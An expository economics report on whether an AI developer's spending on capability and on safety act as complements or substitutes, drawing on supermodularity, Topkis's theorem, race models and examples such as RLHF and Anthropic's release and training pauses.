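# Complementarity between capability and safety investment within a single AI developer

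## The two investments and the question about policy

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend money both on making their systems more powerful and on making them less likely to cause harm. The two kinds of spending are complements if more of one raises the payoff from more of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that payoff. A policy aimed at one kind of spending will usually change the other as well, and whether the other rises or falls depends on whether the two are complements or substitutes.

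The simplest setting has one developer and one government. The developer chooses how much to invest in capability, k, and in safety, s. Capability investment pays for things like larger training runs and better algorithms. Safety investment pays for testing, safeguards against misuse, and alignment work, which aims to get a system to do what people intend. The developer chooses k and s to maximize its payoff, which is its revenue minus its costs and its share of the damage from a disaster. The government wants to lower the chance of disaster, but it doesn't set k or s. It can pay part of the cost of safety investment, impose a minimum standard, change the price of computing power, or make the developer liable for harm. The developer then chooses k and s again.

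### Marginal returns and the cross effect

A café owner faces a choice with the same structure when deciding how many cooks and tables to have. The marginal return to cooks is the profit one more cook adds when everything else stays the same. A third cook adds very little in a café with four tables but a good deal in one with twenty. The cross effect is the change in the marginal return to one choice when the other increases, and here it is positive.

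Now suppose the city starts paying part of the cooks' wages. The owner hires another cook. Food comes out faster, so an extra table earns more than it used to, and the owner adds tables. The new tables then make it worth hiring another cook. Each change reinforces the other, so anyone can predict that both will increase without seeing the café's books. If the owner were buying frozen meals from a supplier instead of adding tables, the same subsidy would bring more cooks but fewer frozen meals, because a kitchen with more cooks gains less from them.

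Comparative statics is the study of how a best choice changes when an outside condition changes. The wage subsidy is an easy case because it directly affects only one choice. Cheaper electricity is harder because it lowers the cost of running both ovens and freezers. If cooks and frozen meals are substitutes, the lower price directly encourages more of each, but growth in either one discourages the other, and we can't tell the net effect without numbers. If they are complements, both effects go in the same direction. The standard theorems therefore assume that cross effects are never negative, a condition whose general form is supermodularity.

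The AI developer's payoff is Π(k, s), where k is capability investment and s is safety investment. The marginal return to capability investment is ∂Π/∂k, and the cross effect, ∂²Π/∂k∂s, is the rate at which that return changes as safety investment grows. A government subsidy for safety also increases capability investment if the cross effect is positive and reduces it if the cross effect is negative.

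### Complements inside one developer and between rivals

Economists use nearly the same word for a relation between competitors. If the café across the street adds tables, adding tables to the first owner's café may become more or less profitable. She can't infer which from how cooks and tables interact in her own café.

The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) lists the two relations as separate conditions. Own complementarity requires that raising one part of a player's strategy never lowers that player's marginal payoff from raising another part. Strategic complementarity requires that this marginal payoff also never falls when a rival raises any part of their strategy. A game that meets both conditions is supermodular. If an outside change raises the marginal return to every choice in such a game, the highest and lowest equilibria both move up.

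Strategic complementarity can hold across firms even when a firm's own choices don't complement each other. Vives and Vravosinos give the example of firms that each sell several products under logit, a standard model of consumer demand. A firm's best prices rise when its rivals raise theirs, but its profit is not supermodular in its own prices. The same can be true of AI developers. Evidence that developers speed up because their rivals do concerns strategic complementarity, and it doesn't show whether safety spending inside any one of them makes capability spending more or less worthwhile.

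### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

So far k and s have looked like separate budget items. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is the technique that most often blurs the distinction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it at OpenAI to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word on web pages. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several outputs for the same request. The team used these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the language model towards higher-scoring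 answers.

Ouyang and colleagues presented this as alignment work, arguing that predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Some of their results concern safety. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, the trained models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. They also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, but showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. The contractors also preferred the trained models' answers, which would make the models a better product for a company that sells answers. They preferred the trained model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and they preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

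Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), credits the method with making ChatGPT's success possible. Lambert says RLHF mainly affects a model's style and fit to human preferences, with a smaller gain in capability. RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. How much capability it adds is disputed.

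Spending on RLHF therefore buys both capability and safety, so any analysis needs a rule for classifying it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, counts RLHF as a safety investment. This report follows the same rule and counts all alignment work as part of s, whatever its other effects. A third quantity, effective capability C, is the developer's capability after its safety work has raised or lowered it.

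Any capability lost to safety work is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in more training on the kind of text used in pretraining removed much of the loss, and the contractors who rated the answers liked them no less.

Researchers measure the tax in more than one way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes a model's score on a general test suite before safety training and subtracts its score afterwards, so a negative tax means the score rose. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) fixes a safety target first and measures how much capability the model loses in reaching it. The second measure is fairer for comparing methods, because a method that barely improves safety can easily have a low tax on the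 first. Whether there must be a tax at all is an empirical question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation research, finds mixed evidence and argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

A negative tax does not prove that capability and safety investment are complements. It means that the developer has more capability after the safety work, whereas the cross effect is how that work changes what the next unit of capability spending earns. Those earnings could fall even as safety work raises capability, for instance if customers pay little for capability beyond what they already have.

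### Race models with one choice

Much of the formal work on AI competition cannot capture a cross effect, whether positive or negative, because the developers in its models make only one of the two investment decisions. The best-known example is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that later authors usually cite in its 2016 journal version.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is random, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely. The team chooses only its safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and runs from 0 to 1.

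Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one team then reduces its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain is ε·es/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε. The loss is ε/n.

The two balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds.

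Suppose a government paid each team a subsidy of t per unit of safety. A team that trimmed its safety by ε would then also forfeit εt, and the equilibrium would move to s = μ(1/n + t)/e. In the two-team example, a payment of 0.1 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 40 percent. The result is this simple because the teams have no other choice to adjust. They cannot respond to the subsidy by buying more or fewer chips, since their capability has already been assigned at random. The scoring rule also fixes the alignment tax in advance, at one unit of race score for each unit of safety.

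Later papers have the same restriction. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge that the winner will donate a share of its profits to good causes. If firms pledge half and value the donations as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity halves, and when capabilities are public the winner's safety level doubles, up to the maximum of 1. Safety is again the only thing in the race that the pledge can change. In the experiments of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe in each round, so going faster and taking more risk are the same choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), on the race to artificial general intelligence, takes the rate of safety learning as given and leaves investment in safety to companion work.

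Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reverses the Armstrong model by letting each laboratory choose what share of its computing power goes to capability research while its safety effort stays fixed. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe under racing from 75 to 53.6 percent, but Gan imposes this change from outside, and no laboratory in the model chooses its own safety share. Tsoy's firms choose their safety investment and how much to produce, but not their capability. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, and includes any alignment tax in a constant.

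Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, object that the earlier race models they review treat capability as an endowment, although real developers have to buy it in markets for computing power and skilled people. In their own model, each developer chooses how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Studying how the two respond to each other requires at least these two choices. Some other models also divide resources between speed and safety but hold the total fixed, so one must fall when the other rises.

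### Safety investment, capability and risk

When a developer chooses both safety and capability investment, a policy can affect three outcomes: safety investment, capability and risk. Safety investment is the easiest for a subsidy programme to measure. Capability covers both the developer's direct spending, k, and the resulting effective capability, C. Risk is the chance of disaster, and it is the only outcome the government in this setting cares about for its own sake. In the Armstrong model, policy does not change capability and risk is 1 minus the winner's safety, so a policy that raises the winner's safety always lowers risk.

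When a developer chooses both capability and safety investment, a subsidy can increase both its safety spending and the risk of disaster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of disaster is proportional to C/s, where C is effective capability and s is safety investment. A subsidy that raises safety investment by 10 percent and effective capability by 5 percent lowers the risk by between 4 and 5 percent. If the same subsidy instead raises effective capability by 20 percent, the risk rises by about 9 percent.

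Conversely, in the model of Jensen and colleagues, a higher price for computing power leads identical developers to reduce both performance and safety. Disaster still becomes less likely if the difficulty of achieving safety rises fast enough as performance grows, because performance then falls further than safety.

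## Supermodularity and why the theorem needs it

The wage subsidy led the café owner to hire more cooks and add more tables because each made the other more profitable. Donald Topkis's *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (1978) turns this kind of reasoning into a theorem, which gives general conditions under which the best choice rises with a parameter, meaning an outside condition such as the rate of a subsidy. (Minimizing a submodular function is equivalent to maximizing a supermodular one, with the sign reversed.) An AI developer chooses two things at once, so we first need to define exactly what it means for a policy to "raise" its choice.

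### Ranking pairs of investments

A developer chooses a pair (k, s), where k is capability investment and s is safety investment. Under the product order, one pair is higher than another if it has more of at least one investment and no less of the other. So (3, 2) is higher than (1, 2), but (3, 1) and (1, 2) are not ranked, because the first has more capability investment and the second has more safety investment.

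Any two pairs have a join, which takes the larger k and the larger s, and a meet, which takes the smaller of each. The join of (3, 1) and (1, 2) is (3, 2), and their meet is (1, 1).

A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For sets of pairs, Sarver (2023) gives a simple version in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, which requires the set to contain the join and the meet of any two of its members. A rectangle, in which k and s can each take any value between their own limits, is a lattice, and so is a grid of whole numbers. If a developer's options form a lattice and include (3, 1) and (1, 2), they must also include (3, 2), which a fixed budget may rule out.

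Sometimes several pairs are equally good, so we have to compare sets of best choices. The strong set order ranks a set Z at least as high as a set Y if, for every y in Y and every z in Z, the meet of y and z belongs to Y and their join belongs to Z. When each set has only one member, this means z is at least as high as y. Larger sets can be ranked even if they overlap. For example, {(2, 2), (3, 3)} is higher than {(1, 1), (2, 2)}. But {(2, 2), (4, 4)} is not higher than {(1, 1), (3, 3)}, even though its lowest member is higher than the other set's lowest and its highest is higher than the other's highest. The meet of (3, 3) and (2, 2) is (2, 2), which does not belong to {(1, 1), (3, 3)}.

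### Supermodular payoffs

A payoff Π is supermodular if, for any two pairs x and x', with x ∧ x' for their meet and x ∨ x' for their join,

Π(x ∧ x') + Π(x ∨ x') ≥ Π(x) + Π(x').

If one of the pairs is higher than the other, the two sides are equal and the condition holds automatically. It matters only for pairs like (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it becomes Π(0, 0) + Π(1, 1) ≥ Π(1, 0) + Π(0, 1). Moving terms across gives

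Π(1, 1) − Π(0, 1) ≥ Π(1, 0) − Π(0, 0).

Supermodularity requires the gain from capability investment to be at least as large with safety investment as without it. The relation is symmetric, so if safety investment raises the return to capability investment, capability investment raises the return to safety investment by the same amount.

Increasing differences is a condition on how the choices interact with a parameter t. The gain from moving to a higher pair must never shrink as t rises: for x' higher than x and t' higher than t,

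Π(x', t') − Π(x, t') ≥ Π(x', t) − Π(x, t).

A safety subsidy always passes this test. If the government pays t for each unit of safety investment, the developer's payoff is Π(k, s) + ts. Moving from (k, s) to a higher pair (k', s') raises the subsidy payment by t(s' − s), which can't fall as t rises. So when the developer's choice set is a lattice, supermodularity is the only condition of the theorem left to check.

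There is a quick test for smooth payoffs. On a rectangle, a twice continuously differentiable payoff is supermodular exactly when ∂²Π/∂k∂s ≥ 0 at every point. To see why, take the gain from raising k to k' when safety investment is s', and subtract the same gain when it is s. The result is the cross-partial added up over the rectangle between the four pairs:

Π(k', s') − Π(k, s') − Π(k', s) + Π(k, s) = ∫∫ (∂²Π/∂k∂s) dk ds.

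If the cross-partial is never negative, its total over any rectangle is never negative either. If the cross-partial is negative at some point, its total over a small enough rectangle around that point is negative.

The test puts no restriction on ∂²Π/∂k² or ∂²Π/∂s², so returns to either investment can rise or fall with scale. Any cost that depends on one investment alone, such as a bill for chips, drops out of the cross-partial. For a large policy change, the cross-partial has to be non-negative across a rectangle that contains the developer's best choices before and after, because its sign can change away from the developer's current position.

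### Topkis's theorem

Suppose the available pairs form a lattice, and the payoff is supermodular in (k, s) and has increasing differences between (k, s) and t. Then the set of best pairs never falls in the strong set order as t rises.

The proof takes four steps. Let x be a best pair at t and x' a best pair at a higher value t'.

- Since x is best at t, it does at least as well there as the meet: 0 ≤ Π(x, t) − Π(x ∧ x', t).
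- By supermodularity, that difference is at most Π(x ∨ x', t) − Π(x', t).
- The join is at least as high as x', so by increasing differences this is at most Π(x ∨ x', t') − Π(x', t').
- Since x' is best at t', this last difference is at most 0.

The chain begins and ends at zero, so all of these differences equal zero. The meet is therefore a best choice at t and the join is a best choice at t', as the strong set order requires. If there is only one best pair at each value of t, the meet of x and x' must be x, so x' is at least as high as x.

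The proof doesn't use calculus. Sarver contrasts it with the older method, which differentiates the condition for a maximum and needs a smooth, strictly concave payoff and a best choice that isn't at the edge of the allowed range. Those assumptions are strong even for an ordinary monopolist. Sarver finds it plausible that demand falls as price rises, but much less realistic that the demand curve is also concave. Topkis's theorem still works when investment comes in lumps, such as whole data centres, and when a small change in policy makes the best choice jump.

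The theorem predicts only directions, and "never falls" includes staying the same. It gives no sizes, so the effect on risk stays open.

### A policy that favours both investments and reduces one

Two levels of each investment are enough to show what happens when supermodularity fails. In the table below, a policy adds 0.5 to the payoff if the developer chooses k = 1 and adds 2 if it chooses s = 1, so it favours both investments and satisfies increasing differences. The table shows the policy's effect on one developer whose investments are substitutes and another whose investments are complements.

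| Choice (k, s) | Policy adds | Substitutes, before | Substitutes, after | Complements, before | Complements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (best) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 3 (best) | 3.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 (best) | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | −1 | 1.5 (best) |

When the investments are substitutes, the best choice moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so capability investment falls even though the policy pays for it. The payment for safety is large enough to make the developer switch. Once it has invested in safety, adding capability lowers its payoff by 1, and the 0.5 payment for capability doesn't cover that loss.

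The payoffs at the meet (0, 0) and the join (1, 1) sum to 1, while those at (1, 0) and (0, 1) sum to 5, so the payoff is not supermodular. The second step of the proof therefore fails, because moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) raises the payoff by 3, but moving from (0, 1) to (1, 1) lowers it by 1.

When capability and safety are complements, both investments rise. Investing in capability alone would lose 0.5 even with the policy, but it becomes worthwhile when the developer also invests in safety.

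Without supermodularity, the outcome depends on the sizes of the payments. In the substitutes example, paying 0.5 for capability and 1 for safety leaves the developer at (1, 0). Paying 1.5 and 3 moves it to (1, 1), so it keeps its capability investment. These two policies and the earlier one all reward both investments, but only the earlier one lowers capability investment, and we can't tell which policy will do so without knowing the payoffs.

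### What Milgrom and Shannon proved necessary

Because these outcomes vary, a weaker condition might be enough. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found the weakest one that works for every choice set. A best choice depends only on how the developer ranks its options, not on the size of the gaps between them, so their condition is ordinal, meaning that it uses only the signs of differences in payoff.

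They replace supermodularity with quasisupermodularity, which requires that if x is at least as good as the meet of x and x', then the join is at least as good as x', and that if x is strictly better than the meet, the join is strictly better than x'. They replace increasing differences with the single-crossing property, which requires that if moving to a higher pair is an improvement at one value of t, it is also an improvement at every higher value. Each new condition follows from the stronger one it replaces.

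Their theorem also lets the choice set S change. Quasisupermodularity of the payoff in (k, s) and the single-crossing property are together necessary and sufficient for the best choices from S never to fall when t rises or when S moves up in the strong set order.

The table of payoffs shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the developer whose investments are substitutes cannot choose its safety investment. If s is fixed at 0, it chooses between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and it picks (1, 0). If s is fixed at 1, it chooses between (0, 1) and (1, 1), and it picks (0, 1). Raising s from 0 to 1 therefore moves the choice set up but lowers capability investment. Sarver's proof uses pairs of two-member sets of this kind, which exist whenever quasisupermodularity fails.

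The "if and only if" applies to predictions that must hold for every choice set. Sarver points out that for one developer with one choice set and one policy, both investments can rise even if the condition fails. Weaker conditions suffice for narrower questions, such as comparing just two policy regimes.

Quasisupermodularity isn't enough for policy work, because subtracting costs from the payoff can destroy it. Suppose that before costs, the payoffs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 3, 2 and 4. Each investment always adds something, so the payoff is quasisupermodular. It isn't supermodular, because capability adds 3 without safety and only 2 with it. Now let capability cost 2.5 and safety 1.8. The payoffs become 0, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, and the developer chooses (1, 0), capability alone. A subsidy of 1 for safety changes them to 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.7, and the developer switches to (0,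 1), safety alone. The subsidy has reduced capability investment even though the payoff before costs was quasisupermodular.

Sarver proves a general result of this kind for a single choice with a price per unit. Applied here, it means that a developer with more safety investment will never choose less capability investment, at any price of capability and from any set of capability levels, if and only if its payoff before that price has increasing differences between k and s. Because k and s are each a single number, increasing differences is equivalent to supermodularity. An analyst who doesn't know what developers pay for computing power therefore needs the stronger condition, supermodularity.

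Vives and Vravosinos note two other drawbacks of the ordinal conditions. The conditions have no derivative test, and the sum of two payoffs that satisfy them may not satisfy them. Ordinal complementarity may also hold in only one direction. Calciano's *The complementarity foundations of industrial organization* (2011) gives the example of the payoff x/t + t, with t positive. Raising x increases the payoff whatever the value of t, but raising t from 1 to 2 increases it by 0.5 when x is 1 and reduces it by 1 when x is 4.

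An analyst can transform a payoff before testing it for supermodularity. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) discusses a model in which firms race to patent an innovation. The game isn't supermodular, but it becomes so when each payoff is replaced with its logarithm. Logarithms are less helpful with a cash subsidy, because the subsidy adds to the payoff instead of multiplying it, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms.

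### How much a safety subsidy changes each investment

To get sizes as well as directions, we have to go back to calculus and its stronger assumptions. Write u(k, s) for the developer's payoff without the subsidy, and use subscripts for derivatives, so that u_ks is the cross effect. The developer maximizes u(k, s) + ts. At a best choice away from the limits, the marginal return to each investment is zero:

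u_k = 0 and u_s + t = 0.

Both equations must still hold after a small change in t. Differentiating them gives

u_kk (dk/dt) + u_ks (ds/dt) = 0,

u_ks (dk/dt) + u_ss (ds/dt) = −1.

Let D = u_kk u_ss − u_ks². We assume that u_kk and u_ss are negative and D is positive, which ensures that the choice is a maximum. Solving the two equations gives

ds/dt = −u_kk/D and dk/dt = u_ks/D.

The subsidy always raises safety investment, and the change in capability investment has the same sign as the cross effect.

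Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, suggest splitting such a response into a direct effect, with the other choices held constant, and an indirect effect that comes from the choices acting on each other. Suppose that k cannot change at first. The subsidy then raises s by −1/u_ss per unit of t, which is the direct effect. Once k is free to move, each extra unit of s changes the best k by −u_ks/u_kk, and each unit of that change moves the best s by −u_ks/u_ss. A full round therefore returns a fraction r = u_ks²/(u_kk u_ss) of the original rise in s. The next round returns r², and so on. Since D is positive, r is less than 1, and the rounds add up to

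ds/dt = (−1/u_ss) × 1/(1 − r),

which is another way of writing −u_kk/D.

Because r contains the square of the cross effect, the feedback strengthens the rise in safety investment whether the two investments are substitutes or complements. A subsidy for safety changes capability investment, k, only indirectly.

For example, let u_kk and u_ss both equal −4. If u_ks is 2, then D is 12. Each unit of subsidy raises safety investment by 1/4 while capability investment is fixed. Once capability investment can adjust, it rises by 1/6, and the increase in safety investment grows to 1/3. If u_ks is −2 instead, safety investment still rises by 1/3, but capability investment falls by 1/6.

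Economists call the larger long-run response the Le Chatelier principle. Sarver explains that it also holds for large changes if a firm's inputs are always complements or always substitutes, but can fail if they are sometimes one and sometimes the other. In one example, a firm uses two units of labour and no capital. When wages rise, it can't get capital at first, so it stops production, but it later resumes with one unit of each. Its use of labour falls by two units in the short run but only one in the long run.

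A policy that favours both investments has a direct effect on each. If it pays a·t per unit of k and b·t per unit of s, then

dk/dt = (−a u_ss + b u_ks)/D.

With a and b positive, the term −a u_ss is positive, so capability investment k rises whenever the cross effect is positive. If the cross effect is negative, k can rise or fall, and it falls if b is large enough relative to a.

Sarver has an example with these features. The payoff is 3ts + (2 + t)k − (k + s)² − k² − s², so a rise in t increases the marginal return to safety three times as much as the marginal return to capability, and the cross effect is −2. For t between 0.4 and 4, the best choices are s = (5t − 2)/6 and k = (4 − t)/6. If t rises from 1 to 2, safety investment rises from 0.5 to about 1.33, while capability investment falls from 0.5 to about 0.33.

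To explain this, Sarver imagines two managers with the same goal. One sets s, the other sets k, and each responds to what the other did in the previous round. When t rises to 2, both managers expand, to s = 1.25 and k = 0.75. Each then sees the other's expansion and cuts back, to 1.125 and 0.375. After that both expand again, and the swings shrink until the managers reach the new best choice. The alternation alone doesn't tell us whether s and k will end up higher or lower than they began. With a positive cross effect, both managers would expand in every round.

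### Own complementarity in a supermodular game

A supermodular game, as Milgrom and Roberts define it, requires own complementarity as well as strategic complementarity. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose capability investment k and safety investment s, and their payoffs are smooth. Own complementarity gives one inequality for each developer, such as ∂²Π_A/∂k_A∂s_A ≥ 0 for A. Strategic complementarity gives four more for each, since raising k_B or s_B must not lower the marginal return to k_A or s_A, and likewise for B. The game must satisfy all ten inequalities. If either developer's own-complementarity inequality fails, the game isn't supermodular in k and s, however strongly the developers' choices reinforce each other.

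Topkis's theorem applies to each developer separately, with the rival's choices as the parameter. If both kinds of complementarity hold, a developer's highest and lowest best responses never fall when its rival raises k or s. Milgrom and Roberts use this property to show that the highest and lowest equilibria move upward.

The table of payoffs also shows what can go wrong between rivals. Suppose the 0.5 for capability and the 2 for safety come from a rival's expansion rather than from a government. The expansion makes both investments more attractive, as strategic complementarity requires. But a developer whose investments are substitutes still moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it responds to its rival's expansion by cutting capability.

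This problem cannot arise in race models where each developer makes only one choice, such as that of Armstrong and colleagues. A choice that is a single number always satisfies own complementarity, because any two numbers are ranked and the inequality holds automatically. Giving each developer a second choice adds a requirement, even if the rivals affect each other in the same way as before.

Best responses can rise even without own complementarity. Vives and Vravosinos describe a broader class, games of strategic complementarities, which require only that each player's highest and lowest best responses rise with rivals' choices. Their multiproduct firms under logit demand are an example. To show that AI developers fit this class, an analyst would have to derive their best responses from a specific model of revenue, cost and risk, and show that both k and s rise with rivals' choices.

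## What makes capability and safety investment complements or substitutes

A developer's payoff is a sum of revenues, costs and expected losses, so the cross effect of capability and safety investment on the payoff is the sum of their cross effects on each term. We can therefore find the sign of each cross effect separately and then add the effects.

### A prize that a disaster would destroy

Suppose capability investment k gives a developer the chance to earn a prize V(k), such as the profits of market leadership, and a disaster would destroy the whole prize. Without safety investment the chance of disaster is H(k). Each unit of safety investment cuts that chance by the same proportion, so with s units it is H(k)e^(−s). The expected prize is

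V(k)[1 − H(k)e^(−s)].

The marginal return to safety investment is H(k)V(k)e^(−s), which is the expected loss from a disaster. Differentiating it with respect to k gives the cross effect:

e^(−s) × d/dk[H(k)V(k)] = e^(−s)[H(k)V′(k) + H′(k)V(k)].

If capability raises both the prize and the danger, the investments are complements, because safety work then protects a larger prize and has more risk to remove. For example, a developer with a prize of 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing it to a disaster gains 0.5 from safety work that halves the chance. If more capability raises the prize to 20 and the chance to 20 percent, the same safety work is worth 2. The safety work also increases the gain from the extra capability by the same 1.5, from 7 to 8.5.

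The cross effect can be positive even if more capable systems are less dangerous, as long as H(k)V(k), the chance of disaster times the prize, rises with capability. If the prize grows by 10 percent and the chance of disaster falls by 5 percent, the product still rises by 4.5 percent. The cross effect also depends on how much the developer would lose in a disaster. If it would lose only a fifth of its prize, because most of the harm would fall on other people, the cross effect is a fifth as large as it would be if the developer lost the whole prize.

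The sign is less certain when disaster is very likely. In Gan's race model, danger accumulates over time, and the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−z), where z is the total hazard. Suppose that z = h(k)e^(−s), so that safety investment scales the hazard down. The expected prize is then V(k)e^(−z), and its cross effect is

e^(−s−z)[h(k)V′(k) + (1 − z)h′(k)V(k)].

The term with h′(k) turns negative when z is above 1, which corresponds to a chance of disaster above about 63 percent. Beyond that point, more capability lowers the chance of survival so much that safety work saves less of the prize. Gan's baseline chance of disaster is 75 percent, so z is about 1.39. At that level, the whole cross effect is negative if capability raises the hazard by more than about 2.6 percent for each 1 percent it adds to the prize.

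This matters for a developer that weighs the expected prize against money costs. The laboratories in Gan's model have no such costs, but their response to safety also changes direction, because safety knowledge takes time to build up. A laboratory that slows its capability research reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. Gan varies how much knowledge a month of safety research adds and calculates how fast three competing laboratories choose to pursue capability.

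| Safety yield, relative to baseline | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% (the maximum) | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% (the maximum) | 44% |

A higher yield from safety research gives a developer reason to slow down, because each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the remaining hazard, but also reason to speed up, because less hazard remains. At low yields the first effect is stronger, so capability research falls as the yield rises. Above the baseline yield, capability research rises again, and the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Increasing the share of computing power that goes to safety research has a similar effect. When Gan raises that share from 5 to 10 percent, capability research rises from 50 to 59 percent. These numbers come from a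 scenario with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so they illustrate how the effect of safety investment on capability research can change sign, but don't establish which sign applies to any real laboratory.

### Scale of use

Capability and safety investments can be complements even if a developer doesn't fear catastrophe. Tsoy models ordinary accidents in a supply chain where one provider sells access to its language model to several competing firms. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each firm pays for its own accidents, and their number grows in proportion to its use of the model.

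Suppose a firm produces Q units and trains the model on s items of safety data. Tsoy's cost per unit is a + b/s^β. Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that data can reduce, and β describes how quickly data reduces it. Accidents that data could prevent therefore cost the firm Qb/s^β in total, and one more item of data saves it about βbQ/s^(β+1). The saving is proportional to output, but the firm pays the price of the data, λ, only once. Its best amount of safety data is

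s* = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where A is the profit the firm loses for each unit of increase in its cost per unit. A is proportional to the size of the market. If β is 1, a market twice as large raises the best amount of safety data by 41 percent. Safety also encourages output, because a firm with fewer accidents has a lower cost per unit and sells more.

We can add capability investment by supposing that a more capable model makes production cheaper. If the cost per unit, including running the model but excluding avoidable accidents, falls from 60 to 50 percent of the highest price any customer would pay, planned output rises by a quarter. With β equal to 1, the best amount of safety data rises by 12 percent.

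This complementarity is weaker for the provider, the company in the model that most resembles an AI developer. The provider bears no accident costs and earns its return on safety through the fees that firms pay for access. While firms are also buying safety data, they buy enough to reach the level of safety they want. Extra safety work by the provider then only saves them money on data, and the provider's best safety investment doesn't depend on the size of the market. If the provider does so much that firms stop buying data, its extra work prevents accidents, and its best investment grows with the market.

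The argument also depends on safety being a one-time cost. If safety instead requires a person to check every answer, doubling the number of answers doubles both the savings from fewer accidents and the cost of checking, so the best amount of checking per answer stays the same.

### Conditions on release and training

Some developers hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. Suppose a model would earn R(k) a month, stays competitive for D months, and needs g(k) units of safeguard work before release. A developer that does s units a month can release it after g(k)/s months, so it earns

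R(k)[D − g(k)/s].

The cross effect is the derivative of g(k)R(k) with respect to capability k, divided by s². It is positive if more capable models have higher monthly earnings, R(k), and need more safeguard work, g(k). Suppose a model would earn 10 a month and needs 6 units of safeguard work. Raising s, the number of units completed each month, from 1 to 2 allows the model to be released three months earlier, which is worth 30. For a more capable model that would earn 20 a month and needs 8 units, the same change saves four months and is worth 80.

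The formula assumes that the model is released before it becomes outdated. Complementarity can fail if safeguards that were too weak to release any model improve only enough to release a weak one. A developer can then earn money from a weak model but still earns nothing from a stronger one, so the improvement makes capability less worthwhile. This problem disappears if the developer can sell the weaker model while holding the stronger one back.

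Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has put conditions like these on its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back. According to the essay, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting harmful uses were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Since the required standard rises with capability, better classifiers are worth more to Anthropic when the model whose release depends on them is more capable.

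Anthropic has also made training conditional on safety progress. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, before pretraining the next model. The delay is mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. The delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

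We can write a rule of this kind as k ≤ K(s), where K(s) is the most capability investment allowed at safety level s. A developer at the limit can add K′(s) units of capability investment for each additional unit of safety investment. The choice set is still a lattice, because the join of two permitted pairs combines the larger k with the larger s, which is enough to permit it, and their meet is also permitted. Topkis's theorem therefore still applies if the payoff is supermodular.

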